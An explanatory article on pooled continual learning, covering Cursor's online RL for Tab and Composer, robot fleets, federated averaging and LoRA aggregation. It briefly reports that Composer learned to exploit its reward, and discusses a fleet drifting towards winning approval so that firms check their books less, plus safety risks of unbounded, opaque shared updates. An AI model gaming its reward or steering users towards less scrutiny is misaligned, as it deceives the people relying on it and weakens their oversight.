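# Pooled continual learning from many deployed copies of one language model

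## What is pooled continual learning?

Pooled continual learning is a way of training a language model after its release. The developer collects data from the work of many running copies of the model, uses it to update the model's weights, and gives the updated weights to all the copies. The weights are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how the model responds to what it reads. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, already trains a model this way. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that most assistants instead store what they learn about a user as text and leave the weights unchanged.

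Developers usually train a model, stop changing its weights, test it and release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Servers then run the same frozen weights for all users, and one set of weights can serve many conversations at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that hardware running DeepSeek V3, an open model, sits partly idle with fewer than about 2,400 simultaneous conversations. A copy is one of these running conversations or jobs. Each copy has its own context, which is the text it is working from, including instructions, documents and the exchange so far. When the job ends, the context is discarded and the weights are unchanged.

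Suppose a copy of the model does the monthly accounts for a small importer. A supplier sends a credit note (a document that reduces an earlier bill) laid out like an invoice, and the copy books it as a new debt. The bookkeeper corrects the entry, and for the rest of that session the copy gets credit notes right. She also mentions that the firm books freight under account 5120, which is a quirk of this firm. Next month a new copy takes over with the same weights, but it has neither piece of information. Meanwhile, thousands of other copies are doing other firms' books, and some are making the same credit-note mistake.

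### How training changes the weights

Training moves the weights in many small steps called gradient updates. The trainer picks a measure of error, the loss L, runs the model on some examples, and computes for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

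θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η for the size of the step. The formula doesn't confine a lesson to its own set of weights, so a step that teaches the model to make the right entry for a credit note also changes weights it uses for other tasks. New training can therefore damage old abilities. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Supervised training needs examples that contain the right answer. Much of what happens at work comes without one, and there developers can use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score. In the version that Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, used, the model makes 16 attempts at a task and the trainer compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 succeed and success scores 1, the average is 0.25, so a success counts +0.75 and a failure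 −0.25. The update makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. For the accounts copy, the score might be whether the bookkeeper accepts the entry. (She sees one attempt, of course, and not sixteen, so training on live work has to find its comparison elsewhere, for instance in similar jobs done by other copies.)

Changing every weight for one lesson takes a lot of compute. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), writes the correction to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, which Mirtaheri and colleagues chose, B and A would together hold 262,144, under 2% as many. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer,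 puts a whole adapter at about the size of a short phone video. As long as nobody merges the adapter into W, removing it restores the original model exactly.

### Where a lasting change can go

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. In this literature, an agent is a language model plus the software that lets it carry out tasks. Whether an agent is a continual learner is nearly a yes-or-no matter, but its effectiveness as one comes in degrees. That depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge and skill, and whether it keeps the abilities it already had.

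"Persistent" is the most important word in this definition. A model may spend an hour of computation on one difficult ledger and improve its answer a good deal, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Learning in Transition* that such effort usually leaves the system unchanged after it answers.

Subramani and colleagues list five places where a lasting change can sit. One is the weights. Another is the context, if someone carries it forward from job to job. The change can also go into a memory bank that the agent searches, into the surrounding program that decides when to call the model and with what text, or into the agent's tools, such as a new script that looks for duplicate invoices. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, compresses all this into one line:

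(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

An update procedure U takes in the experience e and may change the weights θ, the lasting state s outside the weights, or both. In most current assistants, U changes only s.

Text is an easy way to store what a copy learns, and other copies can use it too. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that written stores of feedback remained useful when passed from one model to another, so an organisation can share one agent's experience with any of its agents. It could add the correction about credit notes to such a store tonight. Updating the weights therefore needs a justification, and Patel offers one using the example of learning the saxophone. A student who has never played tries once, writes down what she learned and leaves the notes for the next beginner, who does the same. Patel argues that however many students take a turn, no notes they could write would let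 the next one play well on the first try.

Experiments give the saxophone argument mixed support. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a fairly small model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as a single code repository or database. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no adaptation, 49.4% when it could reread its earlier attempts, and 51.6% when the researchers also trained an adapter with reinforcement learning. Rereading alone produced nearly all of the improvement. But each setting had only 21 to 44 tasks, and the tasks within a setting were similar.

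*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead took a model through unrelated subjects: tool use, then finance, then biology. One method that rewrites the model's instructions improved results in finance by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Some methods that change the weights kept more of their gains. A fleet (all the deployed copies of one model) looks more like this case of unrelated subjects, since its copies work on accounts, code and homework at the same time. The result isn't decisive, because the method carried forward a single set of instructions, and a searchable library of notes need not overwrite old lessons when it adds new ones.

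Agents with frozen weights still do poorly on long sequences of work. In October 2026, the best system in *Continual Learning Exam* cleared 47.7% of the levels, with memory carried over between tasks. None of the systems tested updated its weights, so we can't tell from this score whether doing so would help.

### Forks and pooling

If the bookkeeper's lesson does go into weights, it can go into a version that serves only her firm or into the version everybody uses. A fork is a version that learns for one user or organisation and whose changes are never merged back into the common model. Dennis and colleagues built one that learns overnight. A language model reads the day's conversations, extracts facts and corrections, and writes about twenty short practice conversations for each, and the system then trains an adapter on these. On questions about ten long programming conversations, the resulting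 models answered 80.4% correctly with no notes in context. The same base model scored 36.8% when working from repeatedly condensed summaries and 90.1% with the full original conversation in context. A fork can clearly hold a lot of detail about one client, but these questions test recall, and a model that remembers the rule about credit notes may still fail to apply it in a messy ledger.

Such a fork at the importer would learn both of the bookkeeper's lessons. The next copy to work on the importer's books would handle credit notes properly and put freight in account 5120, but no other firm would benefit.

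Pooling brings what the copies learn back into the common model. The developer can gather records from many copies and train on them together, or let forks learn separately and then combine their weight changes, by averaging them or with a more careful rule. Either way, the result is one new set of weights, which the developer sends to the whole fleet. Each cycle of collecting, updating and sending out is called a round. Patel separates the two operations in much the same way. He expects pooling "weight forks" back into the main model to be the technically harder one, but thinks it will be solved.

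Pooling would affect the importer's two lessons differently. Copies at many firms will have met credit notes that look like invoices and received similar corrections, so after a round of pooling every copy can benefit, including copies at firms that never saw the problem. But other firms don't book freight to account 5120, so pooling would either lose that lesson or, worse, lead copies to apply it at other firms. A sensible design might pool the general lesson and keep the firm-specific one in a note or a small fork on top of the common weights. A person or procedure would then have to tell the two kinds of lesson apart, and an adapter fitted to last week's common weights may work less well with this week's.

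How much of what users teach a model is common to all of them? Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, provide a small measurement, on tasks that researchers designed around personal histories. Over three classification tasks the base model averaged 55.7% accuracy. A single adapter trained on many users' pooled data reached 60.9%, and a separate adapter for each user 64.8%. That looks like a win for forks, but the separate adapters owe their whole lead to one task, sorting news articles, where they scored 86.0% against 71.2%. On identifying citations and tagging films the pooled adapter came out slightly ahead, even though its training data came from other people. So a fair part of what was learnable was common property, on tasks chosen because users differ. (This was pooling done once, and it says nothing about what happens over a hundred rounds.)

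A shared model is also cheaper to run. A fork that changes all the weights has to be loaded onto the hardware separately, and it runs efficiently only if thousands of conversations use it at the same time. Patel reckons that a large company could supply that much traffic, but an individual with a private set of weights might get a hundredth of the efficiency or less. Adapters reduce the problem because most of the model stays shared. Pooling avoids it because everyone keeps using the same weights.

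### Pooling and ordinary retraining

Developers have long collected feedback from users, trained a new version of their model, tested it and released it. Under that routine, the credit-note lesson might reach the importer some months later, if it was selected for the training data at all. Pooled continual learning has less time between rounds, and more of its training comes from deployment. An ordinary new version learns mostly from other sources, such as collected text, written demonstrations and simulated tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes rounds of about five hours whose training signal comes from users' reactions to the version then in service.

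There is no natural border between these. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* does not count a scheme in which a company uses successful user sessions to train a new model every month as continual learning. This is understandable, since each monthly model stays fixed until the next replaces it, but the same is true of a model replaced every five hours. Excluding every system whose weights stay fixed between training rounds would leave almost none. It seems better to treat continual learning as a matter of degree, which depends on how quickly a lesson from one copy reaches the others and how much of the model's later behaviour such lessons account for.

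### Bounded, readable, shared

The third post in the sequence by Subramani and colleagues, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, distinguishes continual learners by three properties, each of which varies along a spectrum.

Change is unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the developer tested before release, and bounded otherwise. Limiting the size of each step isn't enough, because n rounds that each move the weights by at most ε can together move them by as much as nε. To bound the total change, the developer has to limit the distance from the tested checkpoint rather than from the previous round's. Using low-rank adapters doesn't bound it either, because the sum of a hundred rank-32 corrections to the same matrix can have a rank of 3,200.

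Changes also differ in whether people can read them. Anyone can read a written note about credit notes and delete it if it is wrong. If a bad lesson goes into the weights, someone has to find and alter the numbers responsible, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody knows how to do this reliably. The post on safety says some weight changes might be interpretable.

Memory can be individual or shared. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that copies will come to share memory banks or even weight updates, because passing all information through each other's contexts is inefficient. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is an early case, since its sub-agents can work on a task from a shared file of instructions.

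Updates pooled in the weights are shared by definition and, with today's tools, mostly unreadable. Whether they are bounded depends on what the developer builds. According to the post, the risks of continual learning are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and unreadable, and opaque memory shared across many copies is a further danger.

### One learner, one agent?

Pooled continual learning raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether a fleet whose copies keep contributing to the same weights amounts to one persistent learner, in which lessons from separate jobs build on each other over months. The second is whether such a learner could have aims that no copy has. An aim here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards across different situations. For example, a fleet might be one learner but not one agent if its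 shared weights held lessons from ten thousand ledgers and it still only kept each firm's books as asked.

After a round, every copy runs the combined weights, so an aim stored in those weights would be present in the copies too. The phrase "aims that no copy has" can still mean two things. Combining the lessons might produce an aim that none of the contributing copies had beforehand. Or the rounds, taken together, might push towards an outcome that no copy pursues within its own job. For example, if quick approval by bookkeepers earns reward, each round can make the fleet better at winning approval, and firms may end up checking their books less, even though no copy worked towards that. Whether this drift counts as an aim depends on whether it would continue when circumstances pushed the other way.

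## Which deployed systems already learn from all their users at once?

The clearest cases come from Cursor, which has trained two of its models on the reactions of the programmers who use them. Several groups have also pooled the experience of robot fleets, so far in experiments with a fixed set of tasks. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of anything similar for general-purpose chatbots and agents.

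### Cursor Tab

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model's confidence in its prediction is high enough, the editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of the suggestions people accept and reject.

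They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can score an accepted suggestion +0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted therefore gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15. Training for higher reward makes the model show the first and withhold the second. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code. Live training has no group of attempts to average, so rewards are compared with the zero for showing nothing.

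The update relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)]

J is the average reward of a model with weights θ, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. The average, E, has to be over the current model's actions. Each update changes the model slightly, so data collected before the update come from a different model.

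Suppose a checkpoint offers a long suggestion 40% of the time in some situation, users mostly reject it, and an update cuts the rate to 5%. Training on the same data again would mostly discourage a behavior that is already rare, and the data would provide little evidence about what the model now does instead. Trainers can reweight old data to correct for the change, but the correction gets noisier as the new version differs more from the old one. Data generated by the model being trained are called on-policy, and trainers can get them from real users only by deploying each new version.

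In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a Tab checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. At 400 million requests a day, it received about 33 million in two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means Tab mostly learned when not to make one. If they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept 25 and dismiss 54 instead of 75.

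### Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads and edits files, runs commands and works through a task over many steps, so users have far more to react to than a single suggestion. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding sessions. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part to simulate, much harder than the user's computer. Training on live sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

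A round goes like this:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The trainer works out from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to see whether it has become worse at anything important.
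5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint goes to users and the next round begins.

Each round takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the model several times a day. One of the test suites is CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the requests are short and vague, like real ones.

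Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions over the same period. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the first two measures are probably close to what the reward was built from. Unlike most benchmark results, though, they come from people doing their own work. Cursor didn't publish margins of error or the number of rounds behind the gains, so outsiders can't tell how much a single round adds or whether later rounds still help.

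Composer also needs on-policy data. User reactions are a noisy signal, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Stale data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, Cursor has had to repair the reward after Composer learned to exploit it. Short rounds work for now because most users respond to an edit within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, a user may not come back for several hours, and by then a newer checkpoint may have replaced the one that did the work. Cursor expects this feedback to be rarer but more informative, because the user judges a finished job, and is adapting its training loop accordingly.

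Composer probably gets only a small part of its ability from its users. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, and trained it further on a large body of code. Cursor then applied reinforcement learning in environments that imitate Cursor sessions, where the model made several attempts at each problem. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the next version's improvements to larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. The live rounds seem to have made fine adjustments to an agent that had already learned to program.

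SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The published account of the five-hour loop dates from March, before the purchase. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes a deal that lets users keep choosing OpenAI's models in the product. Sessions on those models provide no on-policy data for Composer.

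### Learning from the next message

A reward leaves out much of what a user says. If the bookkeeper writes "that's a credit note, you should have checked the heading first", a score of −1 records that she was unhappy but not what she advised. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep both in *OpenClaw-RL*. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, using whatever follows each of the agent's actions as the training signal, such as the user's reply, a tool's output, an error message or a passing test.

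A second model, the judge, reads the action and what followed, then votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. If the judge finds a usable correction in the reply, it condenses the correction into a short hint, such as "check whether the document is a credit note before booking it".

The system then adds the hint to the context of the agent's own model. With the hint, the model gives different probabilities to each successive token of its earlier response, and training moves the model without the hint towards those probabilities. One hint can correct many tokens this way, whereas a score is a single number for the entire response. But many replies, such as "thanks, looks good", contain no correction, so Wang, Chen and colleagues train on hints and scores together. A badly chosen hint can make training unstable, so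 their system generates several and picks the one that gives the most overlap between the model's most likely tokens with and without the hint.

In the main experiments a large language model played three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated the preference in the opening message. The measure was how many sessions passed before the agent's first response met the preference three sessions running. The researchers trained a separate model for each user, and then one model that all three shared. Only the second arrangement is pooling. The averages over the three users were:

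| Method | Separate model for each user | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 15.0 sessions | 10.3 sessions |
| Rewards only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Written memory (Mem0) | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Written memory (Cognee) | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Changing the weights was no quicker than keeping notes for a single user, but it was quicker when the three users shared a model. This may be partly because the trainer updated the weights after every 16 samples. Three users produce samples faster than one, so the shared model got more training for each session by any one user.

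The three preferences were also unusually easy to combine, because each user asked for a different kind of task and the shared model could tell from the request which style to use. Two students who wanted opposite styles for the same homework would have been a much harder test. The model had 4 billion weights and worked on school mathematics problems for simulated users, so the setup was quite different from a deployed fleet.

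*OpenClaw-RL* also includes experiments with agents that use a command line, operate a graphical interface, fix software or call tools. These experiments pool more streams, with up to 128 environments feeding one model at once. Each kind of agent had its own model. This is technically pooled training from many copies, but all the experience came from practice environments in the cloud, not from deployment.

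### Robot fleets

Robots benefit from sharing what they learn because a single robot can't gather experience faster than it can move. They share a policy, the model that turns camera images, joint positions and an instruction into movements.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks. Four robots restocked groceries, and the other twelve worked in groups of three on the longer jobs of brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Every attempt went into one common store, including any stretch where a person took over the controls. A central trainer mixed this with older data and sent an updated policy to the robots every 50 training steps.

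After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours of data, the policy's average score was 0.95. The same method trained only on data gathered beforehand scored 0.88, so the live phase probably added about 0.07. On the long jobs, which earn partial credit for each step, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. During the live phase, the trainer updated only the part of the policy that generates movements and froze the part that interprets images and language.

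*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) used the largest fleet, with up to 96 robots on five tabletop tasks. Each task had its own policy, which people first trained with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then learned from their own attempts, while operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene.

The method imitates successful attempts and uses failed ones to decide which parts of the successes to train on more often. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of the attempt from just before the end, looks for similar moments in the fleet's successful attempts, and trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. A robot that fumbles a charging plug can benefit from another robot's success in plugging it in.

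On the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. People operating the robots remotely succeeded about 75% of the time. The average success rate across the five tasks, using the largest fleet for each, rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The researchers tested every policy on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the gains transferred to other robots of the same model.

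With only eight robots, the policies for packing phones and assembling a stool ended up worse than they started. With 16 robots, phone packing reached 86.7%. Every robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 96 robots working for an hour improve a policy more than one robot working for 96 hours.

Cars are the most familiar example. Tesla has for years trained its driver-assistance software on video from customers' vehicles and sent new versions back to them. This pools data from many users, but the updates follow the slower schedule of software releases, so the process is closer to ordinary retraining than to Cursor's rounds.

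All these systems send raw experience to a central trainer. Each robot could instead train on its own data and send only its weights. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proposed this to cut communication drastically and let the whole fleet learn from each robot. More recent work shows that such merging can easily fail. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) merged policies that had learned different manipulation tasks in simulation, and standard methods produced a policy that failed at every task. Their redesigned model reached a 90.2% success rate, but it still keeps some separate components for each task.

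Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Together or Merge Later?*, traced part of the problem to the layers that translate between the model's internal numbers and physical movements. If each policy adjusts that translation separately, an average of two policies may no longer move the arm properly. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, keeping the translation fixed raised the average success rate of four merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%. In both of these later studies, the main obstacle was differences between tasks, so neither shows how well policies can be merged when many robots do the same job in different places.

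### General-purpose models

The memory features of the big assistants keep notes that serve one user and never change the shared weights, so they don't pool learning across users. *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* (The Information, November 2026) reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

Laboratories use some user conversations for training. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic told consumers that their chats might be used for training unless they opted out. User sessions can therefore affect the weights of a later model, but this doesn't show that laboratories train on new chats every few hours or days. A laboratory that saves up a year of chats for its next release is doing ordinary retraining.

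Other disclosures are narrower. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 state that usernames and passwords typed into the assistant's cloud browser never reach the model or its training data. That statement does not cover the rest of the session. In 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or data from paid labellers and released a new model every few months. This description comes from a competitor and is more than a year old.

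Grok is the obvious candidate to become a general-purpose model that learns from all its users at once. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, had trained the model together with Cursor. The same group now owns both Grok and Cursor's live training loop, the best documented in the industry, and someone there has probably thought of combining them. But training a model with Cursor could mean using its data, engineers or simulated environments, none of which would make Grok 4.5 update from live use. A laboratory could also run such a loop without announcing it, since users cannot inspect the weights. For now, claims that a general-purpose model already learns from all its users at once are guesses.

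### How far each system is from full pooling

Composer comes closest to full pooling because it learns from real users, updates all its weights, and has gone through repeated rounds of training. However, it covers only programming, and the training signal from each user is mostly a score. If the accounts copies were trained this way, the credit-note rule would spread only after enough copies had happened to book a credit note correctly and received approval for it. The bookkeeper's explanation would not be used directly. Tab has the same limitation and a much smaller range of behaviour to improve.

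*OpenClaw-RL* can train the explanation into the weights, but its shared model has served only three simulated users. The 16-robot policy pools experience from several kinds of work, but it did so for only one afternoon and with much of the network frozen. The 96 robots pooled experience on one task at a time. The merged robot policies combine finished specialists once and are not redeployed to learn more. ChatGPT and Claude Code have by far the most varied experience to draw on, but their memory features don't pool any of it across users.

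## How are the lessons of separate copies combined?

A developer can combine the copies' lessons before, during or after training. It can pool all their records and train one model on them. It can train separately on each customer's records and average the results every round, which is called federated learning. Or it can finish training several forks of the model and then merge their weights. The running copies share one set of weights, so federated learning and merging need separate training processes. Each process starts from those weights and learns from the records of one customer or device, called a participant.

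### Pooling the data

In this approach, each copy sends a server the supplier's document, the entry it made and the bookkeeper's correction. The server mixes these records from many copies and trains the common weights on them, as Cursor and the robot fleets do. Each training step can use examples from many firms, so there are no separate versions of the model to reconcile afterwards. Lessons can still conflict, but the trainer can compare the conflicting examples and drop some or give them less weight. Central training is therefore the natural standard for judging the accuracy of the other methods.

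Sending the records takes little bandwidth, because text files are small. Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) assume about two bytes per token in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, so a long session of 10,000 tokens takes up about 20 kilobytes. If the copies run in the developer's own data centre, the records are already there.

The main drawback of pooling records is the risk to privacy. The importer's ledger shows what it pays each supplier, and pooling puts that ledger in a store with thousands of others. Deleting the names doesn't make the store safe, since someone may be able to identify people by linking it with other data. Some firms can't legally let their records leave the company.

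### Federated averaging

Federated learning leaves the records where they are and moves weights instead. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google for phones, where the training data would be people's photos and everything they type. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats this round:

1. The server picks a random group of participants and sends them the current weights, w.
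2. Each participant k trains on its own n_k examples, usually for many gradient steps, and ends up with weights w_k.
3. Each participant sends w_k to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more say to participants with more examples:

new weights = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here n is the total number of examples. If the importer has 300 corrected entries and a bakery has 100, the importer's weights count for three quarters of the average and the bakery's one quarter.

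With one gradient step per round, this gives exactly the result of training on the pooled data. Let F_k be the average loss on participant k's examples and F the average loss on all n examples, so that F = Σ (n_k / n) F_k. After one step, participant k has w_k = w − η∇F_k(w). The shares n_k / n add up to 1, so the average is

Σ (n_k / n) · w_k = w − η Σ (n_k / n) ∇F_k(w) = w − η∇F(w)

A central trainer with all the records would have taken the same step. This equivalence depends on every participant measuring its slope at the same point, w.

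From the second local step on, each participant measures the slope at its own w_k, and the equality fails. Take a model with a single weight and two participants with equally many examples. One has the loss ½w², which is lowest at 0. The other has the loss 1.5(w − 4)², which is lowest at 4 and three times as steep. The pooled loss is lowest at 3. With η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0, averaging after each participant takes one local step gives 0.6, the same as one pooled step. Averaging after two local steps each gives 1.02, but two pooled steps give 1.08.

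If both participants train until their losses stop falling, they reach 0 and 4, and the average is 2. More rounds won't help, because the participants will return to 0 and 4 from any starting point. The average doesn't reflect how steep the losses were, so the server can't account for the fact that a compromise raises the second participant's loss more.

Participants still take many local steps because this reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with 100 participants holding 600 examples each. When the examples were assigned at random, reaching 99% accuracy took 626 rounds with one local step per round and 18 with long local training. When most participants had only two of the ten digits, the best setting cut the rounds from 483 to 173, but some settings with several local steps needed more rounds than a single step did. For a small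 language model trained on Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a participant, the rounds fell from 3,906 to 41, but very long local training could make progress stall or reverse.

The loss of accuracy compared with central training can be small when participants have similar data. On a standard image test with shuffled data, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, and central training reached 86% after 197,500 steps.

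Sending updates instead of records protects privacy only partly. An update can't contain more information about the records than the records themselves, and it usually contains much less, but it can still reveal a lot. In a simple model that works from word counts, the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words the user typed. Individual updates are harder to recover from a sum over many participants, and cryptographic methods can let the server see only that sum.

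Communication is a bigger obstacle for today's models. The largest network in the 2016 experiments had 5 million weights. The open model that Composer is built on has 1.04 trillion, which take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Uploading them once would take 24 days at the 1 megabyte per second that McMahan and colleagues assumed.

Federated training of language models therefore mostly uses adapters, but even these can be large. For a model with 405 billion weights, Abourayya and colleagues calculate that a rank-32 adapter on two matrices per layer takes about 530 megabytes, as much as the text of 26,000 long sessions. So for text, federated learning saves no bandwidth, and its main advantage is that the records stay where they are. A developer that already holds the transcripts has little reason to use it. It makes more sense for a bank or hospital that runs the model on its own machines.

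### Why averaging adapters goes wrong

An adapter stores a weight change as the product of two thin matrices, BA. The correct average over N participants is the average of their products, (1/N) Σ B_k A_k. As *FedFit* (2026) points out, this sum generally has a higher rank than the individual adapters, so it no longer fits into two matrices of the original size. The common shortcut is to average all the Bs, average all the As and multiply the two averages. The result has the right size but generally differs from the correct average.

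The smallest possible case shows how bad this can be. Suppose the credit-note lesson amounts to raising one weight by 1. Copy 1 stores the change as 1 × 1, and copy 2 stores it as (−1) × (−1). Both copies have learned the same thing. But the average of 1 and −1 is 0 for each factor, the server computes 0 × 0 = 0, and the lesson disappears. Multiplying out the averages shows where it went:

¼ [1·1 + 1·(−1) + (−1)·1 + (−1)·(−1)] = 0

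The two middle terms multiply one copy's B by the other copy's A. Those factors were never trained together, and in this case their products cancel the lesson.

A larger adapter can store the same change in many more ways, because for any rotation R the factors BR and RᵀA have the same product as B and A. To test how much this matters, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, gave each participant's factors a random rotation before averaging. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rotations left each participant's own model unchanged, but the averaged model got only 31.8% right, about what guessing would give. Without the rotations, the averaged model scored between 67% and 87%, depending on the number of participants.

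Plain averaging works as well as it does because every round starts from common factors. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, write out the error that remains. If participant k changes the common B and A by ΔB_k and ΔA_k, averaging the factors separately is off by

avg(ΔB_k) · avg(ΔA_k) − avg(ΔB_k ΔA_k)

Both terms are products of two changes, so after a single small step they are tiny, of the order of η². They can grow as participants take more local steps, and they grow when the participants' data differ more. Participants that start from separate random factors are closer to the 1 and −1 case. Zhou and Shang (2025), in *ILoRA*, attribute instability in the first rounds to such starts and instead derive a common start from the pretrained weights.

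### Repairing the average

The simplest way to remove this error is to freeze one factor. If all participants use the same fixed A and train only B, the average of the Bs times A equals the average of the products, so the error is zero. However, the participants can then learn only the changes that this A allows. Some methods switch the frozen factor from round to round. Ma and colleagues pair each column of B with the matching row of A. In every round they train one member of each pair and freeze the other, so both matrices can change while ΔB_k ΔA_k stays zero. This also halves the upload when the weight matrices are square.

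The server can instead sum the products exactly by placing all the Bs side by side and stacking all the As, but this turns ten rank-32 adapters into one of rank 320. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation*, object that this takes more resources with every added participant. Their server gives each participant's B and A separate mixing coefficients, chosen so that the product of the two mixtures is close to the true average. It sends back no more data than plain averaging does.

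Another option is to average the products and compress the result to the closest adapter of the original rank. However, the factors the server returns can then jump far from those the participants were training. *FedPA-LoRA* (Jeon, Her and colleagues, 2026) measured this jump at the start of each round and found that it was largest for a method that compresses the average product and smallest for plain averaging. Its own method lets participants keep their factors and adds a penalty that pulls each participant's product towards the shared one. When participants had adapters of different sizes, this raised average accuracy by up to 6.82 percentage points over earlier methods.

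Zhang and colleagues align the factors before averaging them. Each participant rotates its factors, without changing their product, to bring them close to the shared factors from the previous round. In the one-number case, copy 2 would multiply both its factors by −1 and send 1 × 1, and the average would be 1, the correct value. *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) also aligns updates to a shared reference, for participants whose adapters differ in size. According to the paper, rotation alone can't help a server that multiplies the factors before averaging, because rotation doesn't change the product.

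*FedRot-LoRA* compares several of these methods on RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019. The figures are average accuracies over five language tasks:

| How the server combines adapters | 3 participants | 10 participants | 50 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the factors separately | 87.1% | 83.6% | 76.8% |
| Average the products, then compress | 87.0% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| Freeze one factor | 84.5% | 82.6% | 77.2% |
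| Alternate the frozen factor | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.4% |
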